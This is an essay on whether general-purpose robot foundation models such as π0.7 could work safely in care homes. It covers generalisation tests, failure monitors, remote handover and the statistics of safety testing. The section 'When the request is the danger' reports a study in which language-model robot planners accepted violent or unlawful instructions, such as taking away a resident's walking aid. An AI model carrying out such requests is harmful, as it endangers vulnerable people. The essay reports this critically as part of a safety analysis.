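In April 2026, Physical Intelligence presented π0.7, the newest model it has named. It has about five billion parameters (adjustable weights) and can use a few seconds of past images. Besides an instruction in words, it can take a generated picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. Ai, Amin and colleagues explain in *π0.7* that they also trained it on poor demonstrations and failed attempts, labelled for speed, quality and mistakes. When the robot is working, they set the labels to the highest quality and no mistakes. This steers the model towards the better examples but cannot guarantee a run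 without mistakes.

As the researchers added lower-quality recordings of laundry folding, the version of the model trained with labels kept improving, while the version without them could get worse. Removing the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks hurt the model's performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. As in the study by Lin and colleagues, variety mattered more than the amount of data.

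In one test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training data had no recordings of these arms handling laundry. It succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded shirts with these arms, controlled them remotely and succeeded in 80.6%. This is an impressive transfer of skill between robots, but a care assistant folding shirts by hand would rarely fail.

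Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's own summary, reports that a robot told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer made a few false starts and did only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The team then used the spoken instructions to train the planning part of the model, without any new recordings of movements, and the robot could do the task by itself.

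A care assistant could teach a robot in this way without being an engineer. However, Inc. Russia reports that the right wording of the instructions can raise the chance of success from 5% to 95%. A resident who has lost words after a stroke may be able to say only "that thing there".

Ai and colleagues concede that, with such a large dataset, they cannot always tell which tasks are new to the model. After a long search, they found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related data from another laboratory. They argue that it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is new or a new combination of known parts. That is reasonable if the aim is to save on data collection, but a care home also needs to know where the model will stop working, and nobody can determine that without knowing what the data cover.

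Google DeepMind, which develops the general-purpose model *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), has looked for ways to test robots in many situations without physically setting up each one. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a video model receives a picture of a scene and a series of planned arm positions and generates what the cameras would record. Researchers can change the scene or give the instruction in Spanish. But the video model also learned from stored recordings, and if none of them shows a resident grabbing the gripper, the generated video may not show realistically what happens next.

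### What 80% means on a ward

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has trained for, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. These are good results for research on general-purpose robots. On a ward, a robot that did 50 familiar jobs a day with a 90% success rate would fail at five of them. If the jobs were new, it would fail at 10 to 20.

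How much a failure matters depends on the job. If the robot drops a towel, somebody can pick it up. If it brings one resident's medicine to another, the mistake can be fatal, and even one failure in 1,000 would be far too many.

A power law gives a rough idea of how much more data such a level might need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot trained in 100 homes fails at 20% of new tasks and that the failure rate falls with the square root of the number of homes:

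failure rate = 20% × √(100/N)

The rate would fall to 10% with 400 homes, 1% with 40,000 and 0.1% with four million. If it fell in inverse proportion to the number of homes, 20,000 would be enough to reach 0.1%. Nobody knows which exponent applies to care work, or whether a law fitted to a few dozen rooms still holds for thousands or millions of homes.

Developers plan to supplement demonstrations with practice. Physical Intelligence lists a method from November 2025 that uses reinforcement learning on real tasks to improve a model's success rate and speed, and another from March 2026 that does the same for precise tasks with a few hours of data. Such practice could reduce failures much faster than collecting data in more homes. But as with DAgger, people have to let the robot make mistakes while it learns.

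### Small changes to familiar tasks

LIBERO-Plus, the simulated test used earlier to illustrate brittleness, gives reason to doubt that these models, despite their success in new homes, can easily cope with a slightly different view of a familiar table. According to *DIVA* (2026), the official procedure is to train a model only on the standard tasks and then test it once on each of the 10,030 altered versions. Some versions move the target object or add objects that the robot could confuse with it.

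*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares 14 models. π0.5 scored highest, at 84.6%, which is some support for broad training, but it still failed on about 1,540 altered versions. The paper's own model scored 88.1% with added sensor noise but only 9.8% with a changed camera position.

A camera change is difficult because the camera stays in one place throughout the standard tasks, so a cup at a certain point in the picture is always at the same place on the table. A network can learn this link without learning where things are in space. When the camera moves, the cup appears elsewhere in the picture, and the gripper goes to the wrong place. Fei and colleagues observed models misjudging the target's position after the camera had moved.

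Engineers can reduce the problem. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) represents its movements relative to the current scene instead of a fixed point in the room, and succeeded in 69.7% of the tasks with a changed camera. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 98.2% on the standard tasks and did very well when starting poses changed, but worse when the camera or layout changed.

| Change to the task | *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | *ΔWAM* |
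|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 9.8% | 69.7% | 60.9% |
| Object layout | 67.3% | 82.1% | 58.4% |
| Robot's starting pose | – | 66.0% | 96.2% |
| Wording | – | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | – | 98.3% | 86.8% |

The models have different weak points. One fails on about a third of tasks when the arm starts in a different pose. Another completes nearly all of these but fails on four in ten tasks when objects move. A care home therefore could not use a high score on the standard tasks to predict which changes its own robot would handle.

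Developers can object that the test gives the models no examples of the altered tasks, when training on such examples is what they recommend. A model trained with many camera positions would probably do better, but someone has to think of varying the camera first. The *ΔWAM* model achieved its scores without the large-scale training on robot data that several competitors had, so a model's design can matter as well as the amount of data. Newer frameworks such as *MESA* (2026) test new combinations, meanings and positions.

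### When the request is the danger

A robot that understands ordinary speech can receive requests its developers did not anticipate. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested several highly rated language models that could serve as a robot's planner. When people could phrase requests freely, the models accepted dangerous, violent or unlawful instructions, including instructions to take away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or walking stick.

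These tests examined only the models' responses, and no robot took away anyone's walking stick. They date from 2024, and newer language models may refuse more of these requests. But a list of forbidden actions would not solve the problem in care, because carers move walking frames all the time, for instance to clear the way between dining tables. Moving a frame is harmless if the robot brings it back when the resident wants to get up. If it doesn't, she may be stuck in her chair or try to walk without the frame and fall.

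The robot would need to know who is asking and why, and how the resident will move around afterwards. A camera image of a walking frame shows none of this. Splitting a request into subtasks can hide the danger further, because "pick up the walking frame" and "put it in the storeroom" both look like ordinary tidying.

This problem becomes more pressing as robots get better at following instructions. Many of the models that Fei and colleagues tested largely ignored instructions. To show that π0.7 follows instructions even when they contradict its training data, Ai and colleagues told it to put the dishes in the rubbish bin and the rubbish in the container for dishes. It did this much better than earlier models. This ability is useful when a nurse has a good reason for an unusual request, but it also lets a confused or malicious person misuse the robot.

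Azeem and colleagues call for routine, comprehensive risk assessments before language models control robots. A care home could also limit which instructions each person may give and require a carer's approval before the robot moves a mobility aid out of reach. These rules would again depend on foresight, but a short list of things residents must always be able to reach is easier to write than a list of all harmful requests.

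### The dispute over scale

Physical Intelligence's Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg believe that a lack of intelligence has held robots back more than their hardware, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an investor's summary of an interview. They expect one general model to work across many robots and tasks, and want to improve it through practice in real use. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, told a reporter that the field was "progressing faster than I expected a couple of years ago" but would not predict when such a system would be ready for use, according to BusinessGhana. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, was less cautious, calling the spread of humanoid robots "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025, as Scientific American reports.

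Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that today's humanoids will not become dexterous, however much money companies spend on training them. Fortune (2025) quotes him as calling the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". He expects there to be plenty of robots called humanoid in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither today's machines nor people. He also advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot because it may fall, a distance that would prevent the robot from washing or lifting anyone.

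Touch is central to Brooks's doubts about dexterity, and π0.5 receives no data from pressure sensors on the robot's fingers. Its inputs are camera images and the positions and speeds of the robot's parts. More recordings of this kind would cover more rooms and objects, but neither they nor pictures from the web would directly show how firmly the robot is pressing.

Robots can do more without a sense of touch than one might expect. π0.7 folded shirts, made espresso and peeled vegetables with simple two-fingered grippers. A camera shows fairly well whether a shirt is folded, but it may not reveal pain like that caused by the Waseda robot's fingers.

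Brooks's objection is therefore strongest for tasks that involve a person's body. It is weaker for fetching, tidying and laundry, and wheeled robots with two arms avoid the danger of falling over. Engineers could also answer part of the objection by fitting touch sensors and collecting new data with them, but the existing recordings would help much less with touch than they do with recognising objects.

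Concept shift is another difficulty, as with the yellow card whose meaning changed on Monday. A robot can learn only the old rule from last year's recordings, however many hospitals they come from. Spoken instructions may help more than additional data, since a nurse could tell the robot the new rule. But she would have to think to do so, and π0.5, at least, could handle only relatively simple instructions.

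### From laundry to patients

There seem to be no published tests of a general-purpose vision-language-action model with patients or care-home residents. Physical Intelligence names hospitals among the "messy" environments where robots will need to generalise well, but its published tests are mostly of housework and handling objects. The Dresden comparison was closer to medicine, but it used an artificial abdomen. Videos of robots tidying kitchens cannot substitute for tests with patients or residents, because a successful clip does not show how many attempts failed or how the robot would respond to a person in its way.

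Companies are still adapting the models to one job at a time. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* reports that Physical Intelligence and its competitor Generalist opened waiting lists for paid access to their best models in October 2026. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that lets customers upload their own data to train the model further for their robots. The company says this takes much less data than training a model from scratch. A hospital would still have to collect recordings on its own wards, where patients may not want to be filmed.

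*Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "real-world robotic applications are not easy". One of its partners already uses robots to fold customers' laundry in homes and laundromats. In an account published by Physical Intelligence, the partner reports better folding, faster work and progress in reducing how often its remote specialists have to intervene. Laundry would be a sensible first job in a care home, because a half-folded towel can lie on the table until a specialist is free to help.

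## Detecting an unfamiliar situation and handing over to a person

Another way to handle gaps in stored data is to accept that some situations will be new, have a program watch for them, and arrange for a person to take over. The remote specialists who help laundry-folding robots when they get stuck are one example. In their 2022 paper on out-of-distribution data, Sinha and colleagues divide this work into three timescales. Within a fraction of a second, the robot has to detect an unfamiliar input and choose a safe action. Over a whole task, it has to distinguish an occasional error from a lasting problem. Over weeks and months, engineers use the recorded failures to retrain it.

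### Three ways to recognise the unfamiliar

A network converts each camera picture into a list of numbers, called features, before it produces an answer. Pictures that the network treats as similar have similar features, so a monitor can store the features from past runs and measure how far a new picture lies from its nearest neighbours among them. *SAFE* (2025), on failure detection for vision-language-action models, tests a version with separate stores for successful and failed runs:

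score = d(e, successes) − d(e, failures)

Here e stands for the current features and d for distance. If a robot reaching for a beaker is 0.6 away from past successes and 0.2 away from past failures, its score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which suggests trouble. But distance is a poor measure of danger, because harmless new curtains may be far from everything in the stored data, while scalding tea looks the same as lukewarm tea.

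Engineers can also train several networks for the same job and measure how much their answers differ. Suppose five networks estimate the distance to an ordinary mug as 41, 42, 41, 43 and 42 cm, a standard deviation of less than 1 cm. For a lidded beaker with two handles, they answer 35, 52, 44, 29 and 60 cm, with a standard deviation of 11 cm, so the robot should not reach for it yet. The networks agree on the mug because their training data covered mugs, but each extrapolates differently to the beaker.

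*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that this method requires training several networks, and that their uncertainty estimates can get worse under distribution shift. If all five networks learned from daytime pictures, they may agree on the same wrong answer at night. A less demanding variant has one policy generate several possible movements and compares them. In the tests by *SAFE*, generating ten movements instead of one still slowed two models down by factors of 1.5 and 2.2.

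A third detector is a language model that judges whether a scene makes sense. Camera software describes the scene in words, such as "a hoist in the doorway, a man on the floor beside it", and the model decides whether the robot should carry on. Because the model was trained on text from the web, it may recognise a hazard that no engineer listed, but only if the camera software includes that hazard in its description.

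Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, tested language models on written scenarios for an air taxi. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it called for an emergency measure in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. When it had to answer at once, it did so in 65% and 6%. Llama 2, a much smaller model, reached 52% and 46%, hardly better than chance. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to the abilities of current models.

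### A threshold from past runs

Most of these detectors output a score, and the robot stops when the score exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting this threshold. Engineers collect n successful runs, note the highest score in each, and sort these scores from lowest to highest. If they tolerate a false alarm in a share a of ordinary runs, the threshold is the score ranked (n + 1)(1 − a) from the bottom, rounded up if necessary. With 99 runs and a tolerated rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th score, because 100 × 0.95 = 95.

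If tomorrow's run is an ordinary one like the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it lands above the 95th score, in one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5% for any detector, however crude.

A monitor's alarm threshold needs to be calibrated on whole runs, because false alarms add up over repeated checks. If a monitor had a 5% false-alarm rate at every check, 60 independent checks would produce at least one alarm in 95% of ordinary runs (1 − 0.95^60). *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a refined version of this calibration, in which the threshold changes during the task, as it did in the feeding monitor.

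A stricter limit needs more runs, at least 19 for a rate of 5% and 999 for 0.1%. The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have collected. With the set they actually have, the true rate will usually lie between 2% and 10%. The method limits only false alarms, so a monitor that raised the alarm at random in 5% of runs would also meet the limit.

### A robot that asks which cup

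An early use of this method in robotics was to decide when a robot should ask a question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system in which a language model lists possible next steps and assigns a confidence to each. Calibration on 400 examples sets a minimum confidence, and the robot keeps every option that reaches it. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person for help.

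Suppose the minimum is 25% and a resident says, "Bring me my cup." If the model gives the blue cup 55% and the white one 35%, the robot asks which she means. If it gives the blue cup 90%, the robot fetches it.

A mobile robot using KnowNo in an office kitchen had a target of 85% correct plans. It chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It completed the task in only 76%, because a correct plan can still fail in execution. The robot asked for help in 67% of trials, compared with 81% under a simpler rule with the same planning success. In a longer task, sorting toy food, the robot met its target of 75% almost exactly, but it needed help at least once in 92% of trials.

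When Ren and colleagues used a language model that was worse at choosing among the options, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, while the share of trials in which the robot asked a question rose to 86%. This is useful because a weaker model led the robot to ask for help more often rather than make more mistakes. However, the guarantee assumes that the written description includes every relevant object and that the person answers correctly, whereas a resident with dementia might choose her neighbour's cup.

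### When the ward no longer resembles the calibration runs

The counting argument works only if the new run is similar enough to the calibration runs that it could have been any one of the 100, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Suppose a care home calibrates a monitor by day and dims the corridor lights at ten in the evening. All the scores may rise, so that nearly every run triggers an alarm. Or the detector may fail to respond to the change, and the robot drives on although its camera software no longer recognises walking frames. The method rules out neither outcome because none of the 99 calibration runs took place at night, so its guarantee does not hold under the kind of shift it is supposed to detect.

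Xu and colleagues, most of them at the Toyota Research Institute, saw the first of these problems with a two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. They calibrated their detectors on familiar runs, then crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green cloth when its training had included only white and grey ones. Most detectors performed worse, and some classed nearly all successful runs as failures. The researchers note that these runs were often slow or jerky, so the alarms had some basis.

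Recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but nobody can collect such runs for a situation that has not happened yet. The threshold did still work in simulation when the camera moved up by 10 cm in the middle of the task.

### How well current monitors work

Xu and colleagues trained their detectors only on successful runs, because failures are too varied to collect in full. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. With the best detector for each test, they reached about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. The alarms often came at a sensible moment, such as when a hammer slipped during a pass from one arm to the other. But the detectors sometimes relied more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

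A general-purpose robot keeps receiving new tasks and can do some of them, so a monitor that treats everything new as a failure is a bad match for it. *SAFE* therefore predicts failure instead of detecting novelty. It trains a small network on successful and failed runs to recognise signs of failure in the vision-language-action model's internal features. The idea came from observing that these features moved into the same region of feature space during failures in quite different tasks.

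On simulated tasks that were absent from its training, this network achieved an average AUC of 0.78 (the measure used for the feeding monitor, where 0.5 is guessing). The best distance measure reached 0.74. The model's confidence scores for its own movements reached only 0.54 to 0.62, so they were of little use as a warning. The team also tested the detectors on 13 tasks with a real robot, using 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, and the new detector again did best.

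Training a detector on failed runs is a problem on a ward because somebody has to let the robot fail, as with DAgger. A detector trained only on successful runs avoids this, but it may raise the alarm whenever a nurse gives the robot a new job.

Two papers address weak points of these monitors. *FailureSpot* (2026) tries to identify when a run begins to go wrong. For this, researchers marked recordings frame by frame to show when the robot missed its target, got stuck or moved about aimlessly. Timing matters in care because an alarm is of little use after the robot has spilled a drink. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds deliberately altered cases to training and calibration to make the detector more robust under distribution shift.

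Such alterations can mislead the people who test the monitor. If every dark picture in the training set comes from a failed run, the monitor may learn to detect darkness rather than failure. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* therefore recommends testing with kinds of alteration the monitor was not trained on.

### Twelve alerts for one real one

As with the feeding monitor, even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose a robot makes 50 runs a day and one run in 200 is unfamiliar. A monitor that catches 90% of the unfamiliar runs and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others would produce, on average, 0.225 real alerts and 2.49 false ones a day. Staff would receive about 2.7 alerts a day, of which about 8% would be real.

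| Unfamiliar runs caught | False alarms in ordinary runs | Alerts per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 2.7 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 47% |
| 74% | 26% | 13.1 | 1.4% |

The last row assumes a balanced accuracy of 74%, with equal rates of the two kinds of error. It is only an illustration, because the towel-folding robot failed far more often than once in 200 runs.

With the monitor in the first row, a nurse would deal with about twelve alerts for each real one, and a real one would come every four or five days. She would probably start to dismiss alerts without looking, especially on a ward like the one in Badalona, where all 14 fall alarms were false. Raising the threshold would prevent most of the false alerts, but the monitor would also miss more real cases. The second row therefore requires a better detector, and setting its threshold takes at least 199 calibration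 runs.

Some of the real alerts would also be unnecessary, because an unfamiliar sight is often harmless. *PATCH* (2026) argues that existing monitors do not reliably separate such changes from real risks. Its method concentrates on the part of the picture that the robot's next movement will use, and discounts changes caused by the robot's own motion. It should therefore raise an alarm for a hand next to the gripper but not for a visitor's balloon at the edge of the picture. On real robots, the method has interrupted a policy and let it resume afterwards.

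### Problems that show only over a whole task

A robot can sometimes tolerate a single error but not a series of them. Sinha and colleagues ask how many missed detections in a row are tolerable, and how the robot can recognise such a series before it is too late. Suppose a camera program misses a person in 1% of pictures, independently each time. Three misses in a row then have a probability of one in a million. At ten pictures a second, that would happen by chance about once in 28 hours of watching people. If it happens three times in ten minutes, the errors almost certainly have a common cause, such as dimmed lights or a smear on the lens.

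The robot can then reduce the problem by slowing down, keeping to the lit corridor or leaving the remaining deliveries for the morning. Sinha and colleagues recommend this general approach because a robot that stays in familiar conditions needs its emergency measures less often.

In other failures, each movement looks normal but the robot achieves nothing, as when π0.5 repeatedly opened and closed a drawer. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor with two parts. One checks whether the policy's successive plans are consistent with each other. The other uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress. This second check should catch a robot that has been wiping the same clean spot for two minutes, which the first would miss.

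### Gaining time for a decision

After an alarm, the robot still has to do something until help arrives. Whatever it does must not create a new hazard, and Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that makes an emergency landing on a busy road. A handover is safe only if the robot can hold a safe state for longer than the whole handover takes:

safe holding time > detection + noticing the alert + reaching the controls + understanding the scene

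With invented values of 1, 20, 60 and 15 seconds for a nurse in the next room, the robot has to manage alone for 96 seconds. A robot holding a towel can easily wait that long, but a patient halfway out of a chair may have strength for only a second or two. A remote operator doesn't have to walk to the room, but has to connect and may know nothing about the patient.

A robot may gain time for a slow decision by keeping safe options within reach. In the 2024 study of language-model monitors, Sinha and colleagues gave a drone a fast detector, which compared a description of the scene with past ones in about 0.03 seconds, and a slow language model, which decided what to do about an anomaly. The drone planned its flight so that it could still reach either of two emergency landing areas when the answer came, which usually meant slowing down after a warning. In 500 simulated scenarios, it always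 reached the area the language model chose. A planner that did not account for the model's delay succeeded in 23%, and one that looked for an escape route only after detecting a dangerous event succeeded in 15%.

The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the model's answer. When timed, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning took 19 seconds on average, during which a drone flying at 2.5 metres per second would travel 47 metres. The method therefore works only if somebody knows the longest possible delay and the robot can keep its alternative courses of action available for that long.

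People are slow to respond, so a care robot could start preparing for a handover at the first warning. If it is walking with a resident, it could slow down and steer towards the nearest chair, so that the resident can still sit down if the nurse decides they should.

### Välkky on a neurological ward

The trial of Välkky, a humanoid robot that nurses controlled from a distance, showed how much a remote operator depends on the connection. A British company ran the trial in 2023 on a Helsinki hospital ward for patients recovering from strokes. Nettleton, Brown and colleagues (2024) observed it and interviewed six of the nurses who operated the robot, two managers and one patient for *Välkky’s voyage on to a hospital ward*.

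The nurse sat in a special chair, wore a virtual-reality headset and moved Välkky, the robot, with joysticks. Its head turned when she turned hers. Because a person controlled it, Välkky needed little stored data, like a da Vinci surgical robot.

But when the signal dropped, the robot slowed down or stopped, and the trainers had to restart it. The director of nursing said she had asked "a hundred times" whether the network would work, yet the project team arrived to find no dedicated one. The connection was worst in the afternoons, when the wards were busier. This is a serious weakness in a fallback, because staff may be least able to go to a robot when the remote operator cannot connect to it.

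The operators also perceived less than a nurse in the room would. One could hear the motors in the robot's head and could not tell where other sounds came from. When she turned to look for the source, the motors made more noise. Another said that keeping track of the robot's surroundings distracted him from the patient. A nurse said she could not touch a patient delicately enough through the robot. Its artificial skin had impressed the nurses at the launch event, but they could not use that function in practice.

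The headset made most operators feel sick until the engineers adjusted it and the cameras. The engineers could often make changes overnight, which the nurses praised. Nettleton and colleagues argue that calling the trial a success or a failure would be too simple, because nurses and engineers were still working out together what the robot could be used for. That is a reasonable view of a prototype, but a robot that stops when the network is busy does not meet the needs of a hospital that wants remote operators as a safeguard.

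Välkky's operators also had an advantage over an emergency operator, because they were already wearing the headset and knew what the robot had just been doing. Someone who takes over a robot in the middle of a task has to work out within seconds why it stopped, what it is holding and who is standing behind it.

### Who pays for the attention

The Helsinki trial took up nurses' time. Managers had expected training to take a few hours, but it took far longer, and sessions were postponed because the network was poor. One nurse said it was a big strain because "my own work doesn't wait". The nurses who had to accompany Moxi had a similar complaint.

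Companies can employ remote operators instead, each responsible for many robots. Suppose 100 robots each send 2.7 alerts a day, and an alert takes five minutes on average. That makes 1,350 minutes of work a day, and a single desk that is staffed around the clock offers 1,440. One operator seems to be enough. But alerts come at random times and some take longer than others, and a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

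wait = 5 × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. Here ρ is 0.94, and the average wait is 75 minutes. With two operators on duty at once, it drops to about a minute and a half, but each of them is then idle more than half the time. Prompt help therefore requires an employer who pays people to wait, mostly for false alarms. If the company cuts those costs, robots stand in corridors for longer and ward staff end up dealing with them.

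A buyer should ask both how often people take over and how much of the time they are in control, because a company could advertise fewer takeovers while its operators spend more time driving the robots. *AURA* (2026), on robots that navigate city streets, reports both figures. When the assumed length of a takeover was raised from a fifth of a second to up to three seconds, the number of takeovers fell, but the person's total working time rose.

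It is also unclear whether the robot should call for help or the operator should watch for trouble. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment on this question in which experts and novices supervised a simulated robot exploring a tunnel. On a ward, continuous watching would take far more staff time than answering calls, but it is the only protection when the monitor misses a problem.

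### Retraining on the runs that went wrong

Handovers can become less necessary over months, because robots can be trained on recordings of earlier ones. When a remote operator steers a robot out of trouble, the system records the correct movements along with the camera pictures, and engineers can use them as new demonstrations. This is close to DAgger, with the operator as the expert.

*ARMADA* (2025) combines failure detection with shared control of several robots and retrains their policy on the results. After two rounds of retraining, the rate of human intervention had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier system, Sirius. ARMADA had more room to improve because it started from a higher rate, partly because of how it rewinds a robot after a failure. If such reductions continued on a ward, the same number of operators could look after more robots.

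Robots improve more slowly at handling rare events. The robot in the alarm example would meet about 91 unfamiliar situations a year, and its monitor would flag 82 of them. If these fell evenly into 40 types, engineers would have about two examples of each a year. Sinha and colleagues warn that adding new recordings to the old ones may not improve performance on extremely rare failures. They also advise against saving data only after an incident. A reliable robot has few incidents, but its components make errors much more often, and those errors are worth learning from before one hurts somebody.

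The other nine situations are harder to learn from, because the monitor raised no alarm and may not have saved a recording. If engineers retrain only on flagged runs, the robot will improve only in situations the monitor already recognises. To find the missed cases, somebody would have to review a random sample of the runs that appeared to go well. With one missed case in about 2,000 runs, they would have to watch a lot of uneventful video, though reports from staff could shorten the search.

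Each retraining also changes the network's features and therefore the scores. The old threshold's guarantee then no longer holds, even if nothing on the ward has changed, so the engineers need a new set of successful runs before they can rely on the alarm again.

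## Testing and rules for robots whose failures can injure or kill

Besides affecting the alarm threshold, retraining weakens the evidence that a robot is safe, because the recorded runs without a failure were made by earlier versions of its software. This is a serious problem for machines that lift, feed or operate on people, because it takes a very long record to show that their dangerous failures are rare.

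### How long a clean record has to be

A hospital that wants 95% confidence that a robot fails dangerously in fewer than one run in 10,000 needs about 30,000 runs without a dangerous failure, based on the 3/n bound for tests with no dangerous failures. At 50 runs a day, that takes 600 days. One dangerous failure during testing raises the requirement to about 47,000 runs, or more than two and a half years.

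A limit of one dangerous failure in 10,000 transfers is not strict. At that rate, a care home with 20 robotic transfers a day would have a dangerous failure about every 500 days, and 1,000 such homes would have two a day in total. To show a rate below one in a million, a single robot would need to complete three million transfers without a dangerous failure, which would take 164 years at 50 transfers a day.

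A fleet of 20 robots could collect 30,000 runs in a month, but the result would be an average across 20 buildings, with only 1,500 runs from each. If one building's robot failed on average once in 1,500 runs, nearly seven times the permitted rate, there would still be a 37% chance that it would get through its 1,500 runs without failing.

Updates cause a similar problem. If the maker changes the software every month, a single robot makes about 1,500 runs on each version, enough for a bound of 0.2%, which is 20 times the target. Restarting the count is too strict when an update only changes the text on the screen, and the old runs are still evidence about the motors and brakes. After retraining, though, it is hard to argue that the old record still counts, because the new weights can alter any movement.

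Even 30,000 runs without a failure provide little evidence of how the robot handles a particular rare event. If a person is lying on the corridor floor in one run out of 5,000, the robot will have encountered this about six times. Six successes out of six are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39% in that situation.

### Why testing alone cannot certify life-critical software

Decades ago, engineers building flight controls faced the problem of testing for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but one failure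 would be too few for a reliable estimate of the failure rate.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to track how quickly a program improves as engineers fix its bugs, and to extend the trend. In an earlier experiment, the chance that a program failed on a given input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. Extending that trend, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the flight requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

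The other shortcut is redundancy. If three teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote, the system gives a wrong answer only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two fail together about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places.

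Testing can miss this. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who assumed the versions fail independently would then estimate about three system failures in 100 million hours, less than 1/300 of the true rate.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a program makes one decision a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 months of testing would be enough. A program that decides whether a transfer may begin is closer to this case than a flight computer is. However, the tests need realistic inputs, and nobody has recordings of millions of different transfers.

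The figures for aircraft do not apply directly to care robots. If a run takes half an hour, one dangerous failure in 10,000 runs means one every 5,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would call moderate reliability. Testing for that level is slow but possible. Their warning about redundancy applies fully to several networks trained on the same pictures.

Later work on software safety has reached similar conclusions. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood finds that only relatively modest claims of reliability are scientifically justified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

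### Staging rare events

Developers can stage a rare event if they know what it is. For example, they can put a person or a dummy on the corridor floor 300 times, in different positions and lighting. If the robot responds correctly every time, its failure rate in that situation is below 1% with 95% confidence. Since the situation arises in one run out of 5,000, the robot would fail this way at most once in 500,000 runs. Collecting 300 natural cases would take about 1.5 million runs, or 82 years at 50 runs a day.

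Staging an emergency to test a robot can be easy. At El Carme in Badalona, one staff member lay down on the floor and showed that the patrol robot could miss a person there. But somebody who lies down on purpose may look different from a patient who has fallen between a bed and a wall. Some events, such as choking or fainting halfway through a lift, are too dangerous to stage with patients, and mannequins do not feel pain, so they cannot react to it as a patient would. Most importantly, testers can stage only the situations they have thought of.

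### Simulation weighted towards dangerous cases

In simulation, nobody gets hurt, so engineers can make dangerous events as frequent as they like and correct for this afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x on the ward and q(x) its probability in the simulation. After N simulated runs, the estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/N) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that failed

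In an invented example, a patient grabs the bed rail in one lift out of 1,000. The robot drops her in 10% of those lifts and never otherwise, so its failure rate is one in 10,000. In 10,000 ordinary simulated lifts, engineers would expect one failure but have a 37% chance of seeing none.

If they make the simulated patient grab the rail in half the lifts, they get about 500 failures. Each counts for 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002/10,000, or one in 10,000 again. The typical error is now about 4% of the result, and ordinary simulation would need more than five million lifts to be as precise.

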